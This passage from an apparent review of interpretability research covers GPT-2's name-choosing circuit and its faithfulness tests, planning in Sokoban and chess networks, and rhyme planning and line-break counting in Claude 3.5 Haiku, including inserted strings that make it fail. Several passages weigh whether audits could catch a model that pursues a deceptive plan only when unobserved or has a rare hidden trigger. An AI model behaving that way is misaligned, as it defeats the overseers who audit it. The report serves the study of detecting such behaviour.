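effect explained = 1 − D(stripped) / D(removed)

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the originals. Stripping the head moved the predictions 23.1 percent as far as removing its direct effect did, so copy suppression explains 76.9 percent. This is an unusually broad result, since it covers all kinds of text and not one sentence pattern. But it concerns a single head, and McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

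Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less and its logit partly recovers. The two negative heads supply 39 percent of the compensation. The backup heads work differently. The name movers' output makes them attend less to names, so they attend more when that output is removed. Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole cause.

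Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a researcher disables a component. They varied a signal gradually, with a dose λ that is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal no longer favors either answer, and −1 when it is reversed. A later component's contribution to the answer was then roughly a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

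If "own" is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 normally and 0.2 at a dose of 0. A researcher who compared only those two values would conclude that a backup had activated, although the component followed the same rule throughout. Most of the evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test fit this linear rule, all with a negative γ, and the other three remain unexplained. If the account is right, the standard ablations also deliver different doses, which researchers do not deliberately choose. Part of what looks like backup behavior would then depend on how the researcher removed the signal.

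### Prompts that should break the rule

The three-step rule predicts that the model will fail when both names appear twice, because the rule discards both and has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away, so that Mary's name also appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. The rule correctly identified a weakness, but it could not explain why the model still got 77 percent of cases right.

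Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. In one version they added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the sentence, and in a second they also added "Mary sat on a bench".

| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, 26-head circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
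|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit should have failed, but it did much better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. To run a circuit alone, researchers average out every connection outside it. The published circuit has a connection from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeats, but none from the second "Mary", because the original sentences had no second "Mary". The circuit therefore cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and always suppresses "John", which favors the correct answer, "Mary". S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but favors "John" by more than two to one in the isolated circuit.

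They then looked for the circuits that the model uses on these prompts. Both circuits contained the same 26 heads, but the first version's circuit added 10 connections to the original 110 and the second's added 20. These circuits recovered between 76 and 80 percent of the model's score. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads, but the rule does not generalize, because it doesn't specify which of two repeated names to suppress. They found part of the answer in previous token head 2.2, which often attends more to whichever name came first, and left the rest to future work.

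### The score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders kept the circuit fixed and varied how they measured it. They ablated whole heads or single connections, replaced activations with averages or with those from one other prompt, and either did or did not distinguish between positions in the sentence. Wang's original choices had given 87 percent. Other reasonable combinations gave more than 100 percent, or less than 0 when the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher logit. Ablating single connections at specific positions matches the published claim most closely, and it gave a median score well over 100 percent. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports a circuit with a larger logit difference than the full model, 4.11 against 3.55.

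The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 138 percent. On real prompts, the individual scores varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

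Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation helps define the task. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next. Setting them to zero destroys it, so a circuit that passes this test must also include the components that determine that the next word is a name. They showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. That connection is necessary under zero ablation but redundant when activations are swapped in from another input. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network only because the answer key was based on zero ablation and the methods were not, and all three were perfect when tested against a matching key.

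*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether different choices led to circuits that did the same thing and found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which makes the choices matter more.

### Many explanations, one behavior

Even if everyone agreed on a test, more than one explanation might pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a problem of identifiability, a statistical term for whether the evidence can single out one answer.

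They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. XOR can be computed as "A or B, and not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. The network was small enough that they could list all its circuits, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, an average of 536 ways of assigning logical operations to the neurons fitted the activations, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

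They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found matching places for both algorithms, 159 in total. When they enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

The larger numbers come from a lenient test. A circuit only had to answer four possible inputs correctly, with some noise added, and did not have to be complete in Wang's sense. The 159 are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test that researchers treat as strong evidence in large models.

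Different tests of the IOI task also pick out very different sets of heads. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last word. They replaced those heads' outputs with their outputs on a sentence with a different answer, and required the model to switch to that answer more than 90 percent of the time. Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small. Carrying an answer takes fewer heads than working it out, so this result is consistent with the 26-head circuit, but both sets could be called "the IOI circuit". Five models with the same architecture and different random starting weights needed two heads each. Ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, needed between one and five, although all ten were at least 91 percent accurate.

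### What defenders reply

One reply is that explanations can be useful without being unique. This argument came up in an earlier dispute over *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which warned that patching can produce the expected effect through a normally dormant pathway. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of the method answered that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That answer is good for someone who wants to change a model's behavior, but weaker for an auditor, who needs predictions about untested inputs. Wang's rule predicted the right name in all 15 templates but failed when one short sentence repeated the other name.

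A related reply is that other sciences also have more than one explanation for the same phenomenon. Physicists can describe motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but always make identical predictions. Rival circuits, however, may agree only on the prompts that researchers have tried.

Defenders can also object that XOR networks are toys. A language model has to do many things with the same neurons, which may leave less room for alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this in networks that learned several logical functions at once, which had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models has to show why, and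 that seems right.

Others propose stricter standards for explanations, such as a justification for every component left out, or success on several unrelated tests. The IOI circuit has had some success on such tests. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoder features in place of whole heads and largely confirmed the original account. It also found that the model handles "Mary and John" somewhat differently from "John and Mary", which earlier studies had treated as the same case. Miller and colleagues had also seen a sign of this difference, since the circuit was consistently more faithful for one order than for the other.

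He and colleagues suggest making smaller claims that an experiment can settle, such as "some set of at most three heads is enough." Their procedure keeps sampling prompts until the risk of wrongly asserting the claim is below a chosen level, such as 5 percent. The usual practice of estimating a score from 100 prompts led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time, while their procedure led to accepting none in 3,600 trials. It also certified 220 of 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Halving the distance between a score and the threshold quadruples the number of interventions needed. Showing that no smaller set is enough also takes many interventions, with 100,000 to 300,000 needed to rule out every pair of heads in a model. The procedure deals with the statistical errors, but certifying that three heads are enough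 doesn't show what they compute.

### Whether the behavior is explained

Researchers can now identify the heads that matter most when GPT-2 small picks a name, and can describe what most of them do in sentences like the original descriptions. These findings have held up under four years of scrutiny, and software agents have since produced similar descriptions. The descriptions are still approximations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study of the same task had labeled a previous token head. On ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases.

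Calling the behavior "explained" without qualification claims much more: that the model follows the three-step rule and uses only the 26 heads. The doubled names count against the first claim, and the failed completeness test and the unexplained MLP layers count against the second. These gaps remain even though the task has a one-word answer that anyone can check. With an equally good circuit for deception, an auditor would know which heads to watch but could not rule out that the model has another way to deceive.

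## Planning in networks that play Sokoban and chess

Choosing the right name to finish a sentence involves no planning. Researchers have explained planning best in networks that play games, where they can check whether a plan would work and whether the network carries it out.

### What counts as evidence of planning

A chess player who sacrifices a knight may have worked out the checkmate that follows, or may only remember that this sacrifice wins in similar positions. The move is the same either way, so good play does not show that a network plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

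To test for planning, researchers first look for future actions in the network's activations, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict those actions from the activations. A successful probe is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

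Researchers therefore also need to change the plan inside the network and check that its behavior changes to match. A network that had memorized sequences of moves could pass this test too. To rule out memorization, researchers need evidence that the network drops plans because of where they lead, preferably in situations unlike those it trained on.

### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

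Both main Sokoban studies examine a type of network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It learns by trial and error, with rewards for solving the puzzle and for each box on a target, and a small penalty for every step. Researchers call it model-free because it isn't given the rules or a search procedure.

The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers in the 3 × 3 block around it, using a small set of weights, called a kernel, that is the same everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. It is recurrent, meaning it carries its activations over to the next move, so it can keep working on a plan while it carries out the first steps.

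### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network plans square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, in which direction the player would later push a box off it and from which direction the player would next step onto it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. The probes used the 32 activations at that square in one layer, and the network's later moves served as the labels. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

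The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks this gave the network.

They then tried to change the network's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the direction for the step they wanted at the start of the long route. Doing this in the last layer made the player walk the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts and push a box along it in 80.6 percent. Adding random directions of similar size worked in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of attempts,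 respectively.

This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those moves is weaker, because it comes from selected examples of routes changing. But the network also adapted its plans in unfamiliar levels, including some where walls appeared or disappeared during play, which is hard to explain by memorization.

### How the weights build a plan

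In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of another DRC by hand and found that many each stand for a single direction. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. This let them work out the planning algorithm from the kernels that connect the channels. The kernels are the same for every board, so this kind of explanation does not depend on which boards the researchers tested.

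One example in the paper has a box with two equally good routes to a target. The table reduces this example to nine squares and uses arrows to show the pushes the network evaluates.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | box ↓ → | → | ↓ |
| **Row 2** | ↓ | | ↓ |
| **Row 3** | → | → | target |

1. Kernels that read the board detect the box and the target. They activate "down" and "right" at the box. They also activate the pushes that would bring a box onto the target, which are "right" on the square to its left and "down" on the square above it.
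2. Extension kernels lengthen these paths one square at a time. "Down" at the box activates "down" on the square below. Backward versions do the same from the target, so "right" in the middle of row 3 activates "right" in column 1.
3. Other kernels make the paths turn corners. They are weaker than the straight ones, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot go straight on.
4. The target and any walls contribute negative numbers, which stop the paths from running through them.
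5. The two routes compete at the box, where "down" and "right" inhibit each other until only one is active. "Down" wins because its channel reinforces itself slightly more.

These steps overlap in the real network. The last one turns a small lead into a clear choice. In an invented example, "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and each loses half of the other's value at every tick. After one tick they are at 0.55 and 0.40, after two at 0.35 and 0.13, and after three at 0.29 and −0.05. In a similar level, both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the two directions.

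The same kernels let the network backtrack. In a larger level, a path growing backward from the target turned a corner and ran into a wall. The wall produced a negative number, and the extension kernels carried it back along the path, weakening the path until the network switched to an alternative from an earlier junction. When the researchers forced the numbers near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

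They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels. Intervening on channels for distant moves stopped the network from abandoning the path in 85.1 percent of cases. The rate was only 48.9 percent in channels for the next ten or so moves, where negative numbers also have other uses. This is the evidence of evaluation that the earlier study lacked, since the network gives up a path because of where it leads, and researchers can interfere with that step.

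Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network's preference differs from the one its reward implies. The penalty for each step favors short routes, but the path channels do not represent a route's length. The network takes whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one because paths grow at a limited speed. When the researchers started it with two partial routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. An auditor would want to find preferences like this, which match the intended one in ordinary play but differ from it elsewhere. This one is harmless, and the researchers had to set the network's internal state by hand to expose it.

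### How much of the network this explains

Of the 96 channels, 59 hold paths. The other 37 include channels for the next action and for the positions of targets, plus 21 that the researchers could not label. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

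They also tried to make the player take a different next action by editing either the channels or the directions found by probes.

| What the researchers edited | Box movement | Player movement |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Probe directions | 82.5% | 20.7% |

The player-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box. Editing the channels for the next action worked 99.7 percent of the time, but this provides little evidence about planning because those channels feed almost directly into the output.

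The explanation also helped Taufeeque and colleagues fix a failure. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards and could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. They saw that activations faded along long paths, so they multiplied the kernels that maintain those activations by 1.2. The network then solved zigzags of up to 25 × 25. They found similar channels and kernels in four other networks that they trained separately.

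The researchers call their work a partial reverse engineering, and substantial gaps remain. They cannot explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. Their descriptions of the channels are also imprecise. When they predicted activations from the board and the network's future moves, the correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.48 for channels that combine several directions, which is not far above the 0.40 for unlabeled channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the test ignores information such as rejected plans. Even so, no other study in this report explains such a complicated algorithm in as much detail.

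### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It chooses a move in one pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

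The researchers wanted positions that simple rules of thumb would not solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move, and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because the researchers would not have known which line of play to look for. That left 22,500 puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

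If Leela looks ahead, the square h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination.

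Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. This did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

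Leela therefore represents future moves, and these representations influence its choice of move. But the study does not show that Leela compares different lines of play. Filtering with a weaker network removes only the patterns that network has learned, and a stronger network might have memorized more complicated ones. The selection also limits the claim to difficult tactical positions. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

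Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that Leela compares alternative lines of play. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines, patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh, but accepts that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The case for planning is stronger in Sokoban, where researchers have identified the weights that extend a path and the ones that abandon it.

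### Plans that do not decide the move

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied some of these and found that the look-ahead often works there too. They applied the network's move-choosing stage to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what move the network would make if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. Patching, attention and probe experiments gave results similar to those for the solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

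The late layers seem to override the solution because they favor safe play. Of these puzzles, 87.3 percent require a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the solution in 71.7 percent of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same steering and lost 129.

This is a problem for predicting behavior from a single circuit. An auditor could correctly identify a planning mechanism and still mispredict what the model will do, because a later part of the network overrides it.

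In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced a similar mistake in a newer Leela network, using sparse features for both its attention and MLP layers. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and preferred a pawn capture. Turning off a feature that detects one of White's pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 90.6 percent. The researchers concluded that the network gave defense too much weight. They also found that the features behind its top two moves overlapped by only about 7 percent on average, which suggests that it works on candidate moves largely in parallel. However, many features remained hard to interpret, and the detailed explanations cover individual positions, whereas the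 Sokoban kernels apply to every board.

### What carries over to language models

Of the methods used to study Sokoban and chess networks, the tests for planning carry over best to language models. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word later and also affects the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen-3, disabling the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar causal test to separate planning from improvisation, and researchers have used a similar test to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes.

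Language models can also write out their plans, but these written plans are not a reliable substitute for examining the network's internals. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that wrote out a plan to force a win in a game on a 3 × 3 board and made the best possible move, while misstating which pieces were on the board. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models search fewer moves ahead in their written reasoning about four-in-a-row than people do when they play. The depth of the models' search also did not help explain how well they played once the researchers accounted for how many alternatives the models considered.

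Language models lack the spatial layout of the Sokoban and chess networks. Those networks have separate activations for each square, so researchers could guess where a move to that square would be represented. A language model plans words that do not yet have a position in the text, and the possibilities are far more varied than four directions and "never".

Recurrence may matter too. The Sokoban network feeds its last layer back into its first, so a plan can develop over many moves. A standard transformer has no such loop, except through the text it writes. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained new Sokoban networks with and without recurrence. The recurrent networks performed best with two to four layers. The others performed worse and, with the largest computing budget, were still improving at 16 layers. A two-layer recurrent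 network started with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves. Recurrence is not essential for planning, since Leela has none and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network. But an auditor of a language model may have to look for plans that form within a single pass, or that are spread across the text and the activations.

Games differ from deception audits mainly in having a fixed, known goal. Researchers could recognize a path channel because they knew what a solution to Sokoban looks like, and they could train probes on the moves the network went on to make. If a model carries out a deceptive plan only when nobody is testing it, auditors have no examples to train a probe on, and they may not know what the plan would look like in the weights.

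## Planning a rhyme and breaking a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, plans its rhymes. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, it represents candidate words for the end of the second line before writing any of that line. The researchers found this with attribution graphs, diagrams showing which features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

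### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. It relies on a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. It can therefore stand in for the layer, using a few active features that researchers can try to label. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

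aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

predicted MLP output at layer n = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + … + Dₙaₙ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, and aₖ is the list of feature activations at that layer. The matrices E and D are learned during training, with a separate set of D matrices for each output layer. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

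Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives an imperfect copy of the model, called a replacement model. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the prompts used, all of which the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy by adding an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the MLP's real output. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that every head keeps its attention weights from the original run. These corrections force the copy to give exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that it works in the same way.

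Freezing also makes it easy to calculate how much one feature influences another:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

These influences add up to the total input of feature t. For example, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" might, with invented numbers, activate "Texas" at 4 and "say a capital" at 3. If their weights to "say Austin" are 0.5 and 1, they contribute 2 and 3. With an error term of −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.5.

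Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning the least influential parts typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behavior that the graph explains by 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

Because the graph describes the corrected copy, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in the original. The real graph for the Dallas prompt has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They treat changes in the model's output as the best evidence, because a graph and an experiment on its features will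 partly agree automatically.

### A rhyme for "grab it"

The couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected improvisation, in which the model looks for a word that rhymes and makes sense only when it reaches the end of the line.

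These features also shaped the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features for making comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison and leads up to the other candidate, "habit". The result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, since the represented word affects both the ending and the words before it.

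The researchers also tried to impose new plans by injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. In the carrot couplet, they suppressed both candidates and injected "green" at one token at a time. This affected the final word only at the newline.

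This is good evidence that the model planned these lines. It is less clear how often the model plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. An auditor would need to know whether the transcoder missed the plans in the other half or there were none.

A different method has since given a similar result for a newer model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a way to convert activations into written descriptions, which show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that this was the same carrot couplet and that the activation came from the newline. The couplet had been public for some time by then, so the newer model may have seen it in training.

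### What a graph for one prompt leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. They call these cases existence proofs and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention is one of the largest gaps. A graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. For GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit, a graph could show the name movers copying "Mary" to the output but not how the S-inhibition heads reduced their attention to "John". Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model gives the opposite of "small", a crucial interaction between the features for "opposite" and "large" seems to work through attention, so the graph does not show it.

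A graph also covers only one prompt, and its error terms and attention weights are specific to that prompt. It shows which active features contributed to one token, so it omits any feature that was inactive, however important that feature may be elsewhere. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in the parts of the circuit that the languages share. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The carrot graph and its experiments therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme in that couplet, but not how often it plans or whether it uses the same mechanism outside poems.

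The weights between features are a possible way around this, since part of each connection is the same for every prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these meaningless connections with a correction based on ordinary text:

corrected weight = weight × average(aₛaₜ) / average(aₜ)

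where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features. The corrected connections are easier to interpret, but the method handles inhibition poorly. It would also give a low score to a feature that rarely accompanies its target, even if that feature is decisive when it does. A rare trigger for deception could look like this.

Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using graphs in safety audits but caution against exaggerating how ready the graphs are for this use. They write that finding nothing would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

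### How the model detects the end of a line

Explaining how a model behaves across many prompts takes much more work. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this for one behavior of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its ability to predict where each line will break in documents with limited line width, such as old emails and court rulings.

In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That uses 42 characters and leaves 8. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 9 with the space before it, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model can't see how much room is left the way a person can, because it receives only tokens, with no information about their length in characters. It has to learn those lengths, add them up, work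 out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not written yet.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation among them. Storing the count along a single straight line would require either huge activations or tiny gaps between neighboring counts, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Ten features each cover a stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two or three of them are active at a time.

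Attention heads in the first two layers compute the character count. Each head roughly estimates it from the number of tokens since the last newline, assuming about four characters per token, and adjusts for long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97.

The model represents the width of earlier lines on a separate curve from the current line's character count. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Each head then attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between a count and the matching width is at most about 0.25, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. After the rotation, the similarity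 between a count and a slightly larger width is close to 1. The rotation works along the whole curve, so one head can detect the end of a line of any width. However, a single head may give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore combines the outputs of several heads, which respond most at different distances from the end, to separate the two cases.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions. If i is the space remaining and j is the length of the word, then the word fits when

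i − j ≥ 0

The last step is simple because i and j lie on perpendicular axes, so a straight line separates the words that fit from those that do not. Gurnee and colleagues used a flat boundary of this kind to predict line breaks in real text, with an AUC of 0.91. This means a randomly chosen line break would rank above a randomly chosen non-break 91 percent of the time.

This behavior involves a small amount of planning too. A feature for saying "aluminum" helps to produce the newline that comes before the word.

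### Testing the explanation

Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count made the model much worse at predicting newlines but had little effect on other tokens. The researchers also replaced the pattern for 42 characters with the average pattern for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they changed only the six dimensions. They got similar results when they changed the model's estimate of the characters remaining.

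In a more impressive test, the researchers used the explanation to find a new way to make the model fail. They looked at what else the counting heads do and found that the heads sometimes attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to computer code. They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the marker as well as the previous newline, which disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

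The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the most likely token, but a few were highly disruptive, mostly strings related to code or used as separators. Strings that the counting heads attended to more also tended to be more disruptive. An auditor would want this kind of result, because understanding the mechanism led the researchers to inputs on which the model fails.

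The explanation is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles documents whose width changes or words made of several tokens. They also left the MLP layers out of their account of the counting because the attention heads had about four times as much effect on the count.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how well an idealized helix describes character counts in another model. The R² was 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but fell to 0.18 when the range was extended to 300. The shape is therefore not unique to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a description that works for ordinary line lengths can fail for longer ones.

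Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without features, but made little progress because they did not know what to look for. For example, they had not thought to separate the current character count from the line width. Features and attribution graphs helped them find the right quantities, but they understood the features' roles only after testing them on text rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They say the geometric analysis takes a lot of researcher time and is best suited to known quantities that vary continuously. Researchers cannot sort text by deception as they can by character count, because they have no comparable scale for it.

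### Rhyme planning in other language models

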